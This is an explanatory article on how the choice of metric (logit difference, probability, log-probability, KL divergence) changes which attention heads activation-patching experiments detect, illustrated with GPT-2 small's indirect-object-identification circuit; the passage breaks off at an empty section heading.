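# Choosing a metric for attention-head patching experiments

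## What does patching an attention head measure, and why does it need a metric?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network contribute to a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores the values that one part computes, and substitutes them for that part's values while the network processes a second input. If the output changes, the part carries information that differs between the two inputs and affects the result. The method is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this work concerns language models and their components called attention heads.

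"Changes" needs a definition because a language model's output is a list of tens of thousands of numbers, one for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. A metric reduces that list to a single number. Researchers have used several metrics, and a head that stands out under one can go unnoticed under another.

### From text to logits

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Researchers usually run patching experiments on GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token position separately.

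Each head and each MLP adds its output to the vector already at a position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They also show that the heads in a layer work independently and that the attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. A researcher can therefore replace one head's output and leave the other eleven in its layer unchanged.

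What a head does is move information between positions. For each position $i$ it computes weights $A_{ij}$ over that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The matrix $W_V$ selects what the head reads, $W_O$ sets the direction in which it writes, and the head "attends to" position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. Since MLPs work on one position at a time, heads are the only route by which a name early in a sentence can influence the prediction at the end of it.

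After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding. This yields a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only the gaps between logits carry meaning.

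### Three runs on one sentence

The standard test case is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the office. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and the average probability of the correct name was 49%.

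Patching requires a second prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) created one by replacing the second occurrence of the repeated name with the other name. In the example, this gives "John and Mary went to the office. Mary gave a book to", and the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts have nearly everything else in common, including the language, the grammar and the need for a name at the end. Swapping in a head's output from the second prompt therefore isolates whatever depends on who gives the book, whereas setting the output to zero would also disturb how the head handles what the prompts share.

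The experiment then takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and stores the output of every head at every position.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt and records the logits.
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt again, but overwrites the output of one head with its stored value from the clean run.

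When we patch head 9.9, for example (the notation is layer.head, counting from zero), layers 0 to 8 compute exactly what they computed in the corrupted run. The other eleven heads in layer 9 do too, but the stored clean output replaces head 9.9's own output. Layers 10 and 11 then work on the altered residual stream.

Head 9.9 copies names towards the output, mostly "Mary" on the clean prompt and mostly "John" on the corrupted one. The patch replaces a push towards "John" with a push towards "Mary", so the residual stream shifts by the difference between the head's two outputs. Patching a head that writes the same vector on both prompts therefore has no effect, however much the head contributes to each answer. Later layers respond to the patch, so the result includes any influence the head has through other heads, as well as what it writes to the output directly.

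A sweep repeats the patched run for every head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a sweep takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, plus one clean run and one corrupted run. The results form a grid with one cell per head. Zhang and Nanda averaged each cell over 500 prompts. To avoid judging the grid by eye, they counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect.

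All this describes denoising, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs it. They warn that the two are not symmetric.

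### The heads behind the answer

The IOI task is useful for comparing metrics because researchers have a detailed account of which heads perform it. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads, where a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In outline, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
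|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last token to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 (less cleanly, 0.10) | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
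| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 (less cleanly, 5.8, 5.9) | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and produce the same signal by another route |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position, where the induction heads pick it up |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over part of the copying when the name movers are out of action |

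The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the sentence, here John. Unlike the other heads, the negative name movers make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty during training when its prediction is wrong. The backup heads were a surprise, because the logit gap between the names fell by only 5% after the researchers disabled all three name movers.

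Later studies treat this circuit almost as ground truth, though it is imperfect. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant in which the patch reaches only chosen later components, and ranked heads by their effect on the logit difference. Any comparison that scores metrics by how well they recover the circuit therefore favors logit difference. The list of heads may also be incomplete. When the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found some where the discrepancy reached 87% of the original logit difference.

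### Turning the output into a number

Let $m$ be a metric, and write $m_{\text{clean}}$, $m_{\text{corr}}$ and $m_{\text{patch}}$ for its value in the three runs. For denoising, the patching effect of a head is

$$E = m_{\text{patch}} - m_{\text{corr}}$$

and the normalised effect divides this by the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\hat{E} = \frac{m_{\text{patch}} - m_{\text{corr}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corr}}}$$

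A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's score. Noising starts from the clean run, so the numerator becomes $m_{\text{patch}} - m_{\text{clean}}$, and a patch that completely removes the behaviour scores −1.

Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run. If patching one head brings it to −2.1, the effect is 1.4 and the normalised effect is 1.4/7, or 0.2. If patching a negative head brings it to −4.2, the effect is −0.7 and the normalised effect is −0.1, because that head's clean output makes the clean answer less likely. The normalised effect can also exceed 1. It was 1.04 when Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads together. Those heads produced this effect by redirecting the name movers, not by copying names to the output themselves.

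The formulas work for any $m$. With "Mary" as the correct answer and "John" as the comparison answer, these are the main candidates:

- **Logit:** the raw score of the correct answer, $z_{\text{Mary}}$.
- **Logit difference:** the score of the correct answer minus that of the comparison answer, $z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$.
- **Probability:** the correct answer's share after the softmax, $p_{\text{Mary}}$.
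- **Log-probability:** the logarithm of that share, $\log p_{\text{Mary}}$.
- **Probability difference or ratio:** a comparison of the probabilities of two answers, or of two groups of answers.
- **KL divergence:** the distance of the output distribution from the clean run's over the whole vocabulary, $\sum_t p^{\text{clean}}_t \log (p^{\text{clean}}_t / p_t)$.
- **Accuracy or rank:** whether the correct answer comes out on top, or how many tokens score above it.

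A successful patch lowers KL divergence, so Zhang and Nanda reverse the subtraction for this metric, taking the corrupted run's divergence minus the patched run's. A positive effect then means restoration under every metric they compare. A metric can also measure something inside the model. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using a name mover's attention to the correct name when looking for the heads that control the name mover.

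### How practice diverged

The early studies did not settle on one metric. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the underlying idea to language models from causal inference, where it is used to separate a drug's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. They treated attention heads and neurons as the intermediate variables and studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Their metric was the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1, and they expressed the change as a proportion of the starting value, which gives 92.6. A researcher could also report the effect of the same replacement as a rise of 28 percentage points in the probability of "he", or as a rise of about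 4.55 in the logit difference between the two words, since the logarithm of a ratio of softmax probabilities is a difference of logits.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted them by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. Then they restored internal states one at a time, which they called causal tracing, and measured the probability of the correct answer. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at the subject's last token recovered as much as 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. The paper's claim that MLPs in the middle layers store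 facts rests partly on that contrast. Adding noise doesn't create a prompt with a different correct answer, so this design supplies no obvious comparison answer to subtract, and probability doesn't require one.

In the IOI study, published the same year, Wang and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 small does the task with both logit difference and probability, but they used logit difference to search for the circuit. Their corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names. The comparison answer was the repeated name from the original sentence.

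*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) then automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC starts with the full network and works back from the output, feeding corrupted activations through one connection at a time. It permanently removes a connection if corrupting it increases the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a set threshold. KL divergence suited a general tool because it applies to any next-token prediction without a researcher having to name the answers in advance. The tasks taken from earlier work had used different metrics: logit difference for IOI and for completing Python documentation, probability difference for a task about later years, and negative log-probability for continuing repeated text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview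 of the field, still gives KL divergence as ACDC's most common metric and task-specific metrics such as logit difference as the alternative.

Each of these choices had a local reason, but they make results hard to compare across papers, because the effect of a head $h$ is really a function of several things:

$$E(h;\; m,\; x_{\text{clean}},\; x_{\text{corr}},\; \text{direction})$$

If patching a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, the head can matter when measured by the probability of "Mary" but has no effect on the logit difference. The result depends just as much on the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching into "The Colosseum is in", where activations from "The Louvre is in" identify the components that deal with the landmark, and activations from an Italian version of the sentence identify those that track the language. The direction of the patch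 determines whether the experiment tests sufficiency or necessity. The claim "Head 9.9 is important for the IOI task" is therefore incomplete without the metric, the pair of prompts and the direction of the patch.

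## How do the same changes in logits look under different metrics?

A patch affects an output metric only by changing the logits. If two metrics rank the same heads differently, the reason must be how each metric is computed from the logits. A little algebra shows when to expect different rankings.

### From a head's output to the logit difference

Let $r$ be the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. Before the unembedding, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define in essence as

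$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \frac{r - \mu}{s(r)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $r$, $s(r)$ is their standard deviation, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Only the division by $s(r)$ is non-linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything else is a fixed affine map, so a researcher can merge it into the matrix that follows. The logit of token $t$ is then

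$$z_t = \frac{u_t \cdot r}{s(r)} + b_t$$

where $u_t$ is a fixed vector for that token and $b_t$ a fixed number. Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" gives the logit difference $d$:

$$d = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot r}{s(r)} + (b_{\text{Mary}} - b_{\text{John}})$$

The vector $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ is called the logit difference direction. *For What Reason?* (2026) studies how models choose whether to complete a sentence with "able" or "unable". It uses the same construction to check how far each layer's state already points towards the right answer.

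Because $r$ is the sum of the outputs of the heads and MLPs, $d$ is also a sum. Each component contributes the dot product of its output with the logit difference direction, divided by $s(r)$. If a patch changes a head's output by a vector $\delta$ and nothing else changes, the logit difference changes by $(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot \delta / s(r)$, whatever the other components' outputs are. This is what researchers mean when they call logit difference linear in the residual stream, up to layer normalisation.

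The qualification matters because a patch also changes $s(r)$, which rescales the contributions of all the other components. If a corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.5, and a patch makes $s(r)$ 2% larger without writing anything along the logit difference direction, the difference shrinks to −3.43, ignoring the constants. The metric then attributes to the head a change of 0.07 that the head didn't write.

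Baroni and colleagues measured how large such errors can be. They deleted each head's output from $r$ in GPT-2 small and recorded the true change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the linear estimate, which holds $s(r)$ fixed. Over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, the estimate was off by 49% of the average true effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work without layer normalisation, the error fell to zero.

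Those errors concern single logits. They are probably smaller for a logit difference, because the rescaling also acts on whatever the two logits have in common, and the subtraction removes that part. Wang and colleagues ignored the scaling when they compared the name movers' outputs with the vectors for the two names. They found that correcting for it was complicated and produced similar correlations, although a correlation wouldn't reveal an error that is the same size everywhere. In a patched run the model applies the normalisation, so the measured effect is exact, but treating that effect as the amount the head wrote is an approximation.

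Some components affect the logits mainly through the scaling in layer normalisation. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium, which have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with an average made the original model's predictions worse but made no difference in the version without layer normalisation. Such a component changes the logit difference by shrinking or stretching every gap between logits, without favouring either name.

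### What each metric compares the answer with

Only the differences between logits affect a model's predictions, so a single logit has no natural zero. Adding the same vector to every $u_t$ would shift all the logits equally and leave the predictions unchanged, but it could change how much head 9.9 raises the logit of "Mary". The added vector cancels in a logit difference.

Shifts of this kind occur in real models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) examined how the language model Olmo 7B Instruct answers multiple-choice questions. It multiplied the state after each layer by the unembedding to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Layer 31 raised the logits of all tokens without changing their probabilities. Someone who looked only at the correct letter's logit would have concluded that the layer helped.

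One remedy is to centre the logits so that their mean over the vocabulary is zero, which the interpretability library TransformerLens does by default. The centred logit of "Mary" then measures how far its original logit was above the average. Heimersheim and Nanda call the single logit somewhat unprincipled as a metric, but find that it tends to work in practice.

Log-probability has a comparison built in. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

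$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

so the logit of "Mary" competes against a total over the whole vocabulary. Differentiating shows how each metric responds to small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits. Let $\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_u p_u \Delta z_u$ be the average change, weighted by each token's current probability.

| Metric | Response to a small change | Response when every logit rises by $k$ |
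|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\Delta z_{\text{Mary}}$ | $k$ |
| Logit difference | $\Delta z_{\text{Mary}} - \Delta z_{\text{John}}$ | 0 |
| Log-probability | $\Delta z_{\text{Mary}} - \overline{\Delta z}$ | 0 |
| Probability | $p_{\text{Mary}}\,(\Delta z_{\text{Mary}} - \overline{\Delta z})$ | 0 |

The responses for the logit and the logit difference are exact for changes of any size. Log-probability mostly compares "Mary" with the most likely tokens. If "John" holds nearly all the probability, log-probability behaves much like logit difference. If "the" holds most of it, the comparison is mostly between "Mary" and "the". Once "Mary" itself is the most likely token, its own rise makes up most of the average subtracted from it, so the two terms nearly cancel.

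For a small change in logits, the change in probability is approximately the change in log-probability multiplied by $p_{\text{Mary}}$. On a single prompt, small patches should therefore look the same under both metrics, apart from the units. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers indirect evidence from tests of a fast, gradient-based estimate of patching effects. For 128 neurons in the language model Pythia-410M, the estimate's average error was 40.9% under both metrics, and the two error figures never differed by more than 0.03%. The paper limits this observation to perturbations of that size. Patching a whole head can change logits much more, and the curvature of the softmax then starts to matter.

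### Saturation

The curvature is easiest to see if "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers. The probability of "Mary" then depends on nothing except the logit difference:

$$P = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Mary}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Mary}}} + e^{z_{\text{John}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = \sigma(d)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $d = 0$. Its slope and the slope of its logarithm are

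$$\frac{dP}{dd} = P(1-P), \qquad \frac{d \log P}{dd} = 1 - P$$

The slope of the probability is at most 0.25, at $d = 0$, and approaches zero at both ends. Log-probability is steep when the model is confidently wrong and flattens only when the model is confidently right. Now consider a head that adds 2 to the logit difference, starting from three different baselines:

| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
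|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 1.6 points | 1.98 |
| −1 to 1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46 points | 1.00 |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 1.6 points | 0.016 |

The head makes the same change to the logits in every row. Its effect on probability is about 30 times as large in the middle row as in the others, while its effect on log-probability is largest in the first row and very small in the last. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example, in which a component that adds 2 to a logit raises the probability by anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

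Saturation also distorts partial restoration, even after normalisation. If the clean run again has a logit difference of 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −2.1, the normalised effect is 0.20 in logit difference. With only two possible answers, it is 0.08 in probability and 0.38 in log-probability. A statement such as "this head restores 20% of the behaviour" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the metric.

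The flat ends cause problems for other methods too. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes a technique that attributes a model's output to its components by working backwards through the network. The technique starts from the logits because the derivatives of the softmax vanish when the model is very confident, but this makes it miss suppressive components such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

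Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate these shapes with an example patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They plot several metrics layer by layer:

- **Rank** jumps around layer 15, where the correct answer moves into second and then first place among all tokens. It doesn't register any of the other changes.
- **Probability** jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and saturates after layer 18.
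- **Log-probability** saturates after layer 17. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model's confidence can go on increasing well beyond the point where this metric levels off.

A reader would place the decisive step at layer 15 from the rank alone, but at layer 17 from the probability alone. The plot covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur, but the curves bend where we would expect from the derivatives.

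### When the order of heads must stay the same

Saturation changes the size of effects but doesn't by itself change their order. With two possible answers and one prompt, $P$ and $\log P$ both rise whenever the logit difference $d$ rises, so all three metrics rank the heads identically. The single logit can rank them differently, because patching a head can raise the logit of "Mary" while raising that of "John" even more.

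The guarantee holds when a researcher ranks heads by signed effect, from most helpful to most harmful, but not when they rank heads by the absolute size of the effect. Suppose the logit difference starts at −3.5, and one head adds 1 to it while another subtracts 1.5. The harmful head has the larger effect on the logit difference, but it lowers the probability of "Mary" by only 2.3 percentage points, while the helpful head raises it by 4.7.

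A cut-off can also select different heads under two metrics that rank them in the same order. Suppose only two of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have any effect, and the logit difference again starts from −3.5. One head adds 4 to it and the other adds 1. Under the two-standard-deviation rule, the upper threshold in logit difference is about 0.72, so both heads pass. In probability, the effects are 59 and 4.7 percentage points. The larger effect inflates the standard deviation enough to raise the threshold to about 10 points, so only the first head passes.

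Papers usually report which heads they found and seldom print the full ranking. The reported heads may therefore differ between two sweeps even when both metrics rank every head in the same order.

### How averaging reverses the order

Researchers average effects over many prompts, and the guarantee doesn't hold for the averages. For example, suppose the corrupted run has logit differences of −6 on one prompt and −1 on another. Head A adds 4 to the first difference and nothing to the second, while head B adds nothing to the first and 2 to the second.

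| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | −6 to −2 | −6 (no change) |
| Second prompt | −1 (no change) | −1 to 1 |
| Average effect on logit difference | 2 | 1 |
| Average effect on probability | 6 points | 23 points |
| Average effect on log-probability | 1.94 | 0.50 |

Head A has twice the effect of head B when measured by logit difference, but head B has almost four times the effect of head A when measured by probability. The derivative of probability with respect to $d$ is $P(1-P)$, so for small changes, the average effect on probability weights each prompt's change in $d$ by $P(1-P)$. This weight is about 80 times as large at $d=-1$ as at $d=-6$, so the average mainly reflects prompts on which the model is close to undecided. Log-probability weights changes by $1-P$ instead, which gives both of these prompts substantial weight, so head A again has the larger effect.

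Both rankings are reasonable. Head A writes more in favour of "Mary", but on its one prompt the model still gives "Mary" only a 12% chance. Head B writes half as much but changes the model's answer from the wrong name to the right one. A researcher looking for the mechanism that carries the information would want to know about head A, while one interested in which head changes the model's answers on these prompts has a reason to prefer head B.

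Averaging over prompts can also be a reason to use probabilities. Logit differences have no upper limit, so a few prompts with very large changes can dominate the mean. Partly for this reason, *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on automated circuit discovery, reports probability difference alongside logit difference. Probability difference is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, so it lies between −1 and 1. The paper describes it as more directly comparable across prompts on which the model's overall confidence varies. With exactly two possible answers it equals $2P - 1$, so it ranks heads just as probability does, both on a single prompt and on an average of many. However, it also saturates, because any increasing function of $d$ that stays between −1 and 1 must flatten towards the ends.

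### How the rest of the vocabulary reverses the order

On the IOI task, GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names is 3.56. If those names were the only options, this difference would correspond to a 97% probability for the correct name. The actual average is 49%, so roughly half of the probability goes to other tokens.

Let $q$ be the combined probability of the two names. Then

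$$p_{\text{Mary}} = q \cdot \sigma(d)$$

A head can raise the probability of "Mary" by increasing $d$, which shifts probability from "John" to "Mary", or by increasing $q$, which shifts it from everything else to the two names. Logit difference responds only to $d$.

Two metrics can rank the same pair of heads in opposite orders, even on a single prompt. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 0, "John" has a logit of 1, and all other tokens together have as much probability as one token with a logit of 3. "Mary" then starts with a probability of 4%. Head C adds 3 to the logits of both names, which raises the probability of "Mary" to 21% but leaves the logit difference between the names unchanged. Head D adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" alone, which raises its probability to only 11% but shifts the logit difference by 1 in its favor.

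| Effect on | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 3 | 1 |
| Logit difference | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 17 points (4% to 21%) | 6 points (4% to 11%) |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Probability difference | −29 points | 7 points |

Head C is the more important head by logit, probability and log-probability, irrelevant by logit difference, and harmful by probability difference. It is harmful by probability difference because "John" was already ahead. Head C multiplies both names' probabilities by the same factor, which widens John's lead in percentage points. Subtracting the probability of "John" therefore doesn't make probability as selective as logit difference.

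Zhang and Nanda argue for logit difference using a hypothetical head of this kind, which boosts the logits of all names. It helps the model produce "Mary" but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John", so in their view it doesn't belong in the IOI circuit. They add that the head won't show up under any metric if the corruption doesn't affect it, as may well happen when only the repeated name changes.

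*Answer, Assemble, Ace* found a similar split in Olmo. At layer 29, the MLP and the attention heads both added strongly to the logits of the answer letters. The MLP raised all the letters together, so its logit difference was near zero, while attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 separated the correct letter from the others. A researcher studying how the model picks the right letter can ignore the MLP, but logit difference would be the wrong metric for studying why the model answers with a letter at all, because it would miss the MLP's contribution.

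### Are logits the natural unit?

The examples so far show that the metrics differ, but not that any of them is the right scale. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits and logit differences are the natural unit for a transformer because components add vectors to the residual stream, and adding a vector adds a number to the logit difference. A component can easily increase the difference by 1. Multiplying the difference by 1.5 or raising a probability by exactly 20 points is harder, because the component would have to adjust its output to what all the others had written.

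One example is a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. In the IOI sentence, it always adds 1 to the logit difference, but its effect on probability depends on the baseline, which other patches may have changed. This is a good reason to prefer logit difference when measuring the component itself rather than the state of the rest of the model.

Heimersheim and Nanda also refer readers to a post by Dmitry Vaintrob, *Logits, Log Odds and Loss for Parallel Circuits*, which gives a statistical reason for the same preference. Suppose several well-calibrated forecasters have independent information about a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. The best way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the odds, which means adding their logarithms. If each forecaster alone would give odds of 2 to 1, the first moves the probability from 50% to 67%, the second to 80%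 and the third to 89%. Their evidence is equally strong, but the probability gains are 17, 13 and 9 points, so the last forecaster appears to contribute the least. In log-odds, each adds 0.69. With two possible answers, the log-odds equal the logit difference, so a network can combine evidence from separate circuits by simple addition.

Vaintrob says that this is neither a theorem nor even a soft law, and that it stops holding once the model or its features become complicated. Heimersheim and Nanda also concede that the correspondence holds only up to layer normalisation, and that it fails for a component whose output depends on the logit difference it receives. Their main support for the unit is that it works well in practice.

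The exceptions are common enough to affect how one reads a sweep. Backup heads compensate when another head stops working, so the change in logit difference can be much smaller than what the missing head used to write. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation recovers about 70% of the loss, which would leave a head that wrote +1 with a measured effect of only 0.3. Indirect effects can also be nonlinear. The S-inhibition heads influence the answer by redirecting the name movers' attention, and attention weights come from a softmax that has its own flat regions. Patching a head measures its effect through all the later layers, so the change in logit difference needn't be linear in what the head wrote, even though the logit difference is linear in what reaches the end of the residual stream.

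The linearity argument for logit difference is therefore strongest for heads that write directly to the output, and weaker for heads that act through other heads. Even for these indirect heads, logit difference avoids the extra nonlinearity of the final softmax. However, linearity does not prevent false positives, because a patch can raise the difference just by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

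Probabilities have some uses that logits don't. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports both and gives three reasons for including probabilities: they show where an answer stands in the whole vocabulary, allow comparison between models whose logits have different scales, and separate changes specific to the answer from changes that affect every token. A logit difference also removes changes that affect every token equally, but it doesn't have the other two advantages. For example, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" can be 3 whether the probability of "Mary" is 95% or 1%.

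## Which heads does each metric find, and which does it miss?

The worked examples show that metrics can disagree about a head, but not how often they do in a real model. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and Nanda, who scored the same head patches by logit difference, probability and KL divergence. Their results are early (2023) and cover small models (GPT-2 small on two tasks and a four-layer transformer on a third). When the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence, the metrics agreed fairly well about which heads help the model, but less about which heads hurt it.

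### Three metrics on the IOI task

For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda ran a denoising sweep over all 144 heads, using 500 prompts and their cut-off of two standard deviations. They corrupted only the second "John", either by token replacement, which changes it to "Mary", or by Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to that token's vector. The correct name's average probability is 48% in the clean run, 3% with token replacement and 13% with noise.

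| Corruption | Metric | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Gaussian noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
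| Gaussian noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With token replacement, all three metrics find the same five positive heads: an induction head (5.5), three S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) and a name mover (9.9). They differ only on 11.10, a negative name mover that probability misses.

With Gaussian noise, the lists diverge more. Logit difference finds the same seven heads as before and adds the duplicate-token head 3.0. Probability and KL divergence both miss 8.10 and 9.9, even though 9.9 is one of the heads that write the answer. They also list 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps with the task by signalling that a name is a repeat. Zhang and Nanda examined its attention and found that this behaviour largely disappears under noise, so they suspect that the corruption breaks the head. Logit difference also gives 0.10 a negative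 effect, but it is too small to pass the cut-off.

Four heads pass in all six rows: 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 10.7. However, agreement between metrics doesn't mean a list is complete, since no metric finds the name movers 9.6 and 10.0, the S-inhibition head 7.3 or the induction head 6.9. The longest correct list, from logit difference under noise, contains 8 of the circuit's 26 heads. Some misses are unsurprising, because backup heads do little while the name movers are working. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the full circuit also takes path patching and a good deal of manual inspection.

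### The floor under probability

Probability misses 11.10 because a probability can't fall below zero, which limits how negative a patching effect can be:

$$E = p_{\text{patch}} - p_{\text{corr}} \ge -p_{\text{corr}}$$

With token replacement, $p_{\text{corr}}$ is about 0.03, so no head can have an average effect below about −0.03. The mean effect over heads is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 0.015, which puts the lower cut-off at $0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$. A negative head is therefore detected only if its effect falls between about −0.03 and −0.027. Head 10.7 is detected, but head 11.10 scores −0.022 and is missed, even though it removes almost three quarters of the correct name's remaining probability.

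The cut-offs are uneven when converted into logits. If every prompt had the average corrupted probability of 3%, a helpful head would pass the test by raising the logit of "Mary" by about 0.8 relative to all other tokens, but a harmful head would have to lower it by about 2.3.

More generally, if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects over heads, probability can detect a negative head only when

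$$p_{\text{corr}} > 2\sigma - \mu$$

Strong positive heads make this condition harder to meet because their large effects increase $\sigma$. Gaussian noise leaves the correct name with a probability of 13%, and the probability metric then finds both negative name movers.

Zhang and Nanda tested this explanation with a stronger corruption, taken from the original IOI study, that replaces all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob went to the office. Carol gave a book to". The prompt no longer mentions Mary, and the average probability of "Mary" drops to 0.0005. As expected, probability detects neither negative name mover, while logit difference still can. With a baseline this low, if a single helpful head raised the probability of "Mary" by just over 0.3 percentage points and no other positive head had any effect, the lower cut-off would already be below the floor, and no negative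 head could reach it.

How far a head can lower the probability of the correct answer also varies between tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports this probability for Google's Gemma-2 models after the labels in the prompt were corrupted. It was 0.04 for translation, 0.17 for capital cities and 0.35 for antonyms, which are easier to guess from the question alone. A head could therefore lower the probability by at most 4 percentage points on translation, but by up to 35 on antonyms. If a sweep by probability found negative heads for antonyms and none for translation, the difference in baselines could fully explain the result.

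Zhang and Nanda recommend generally avoiding probability because of this problem. Their argument is strongest for the case they tested, raw probability in denoising experiments with a strong corruption. Their comparison doesn't include log-probability or noising, either of which would avoid the floor. Log-probability can fall without limit. Noising starts from the clean run, where the correct name has a probability of 48%, so removing a negative head's contribution should raise that probability, which has plenty of room to rise.

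### Corrupting the other two names

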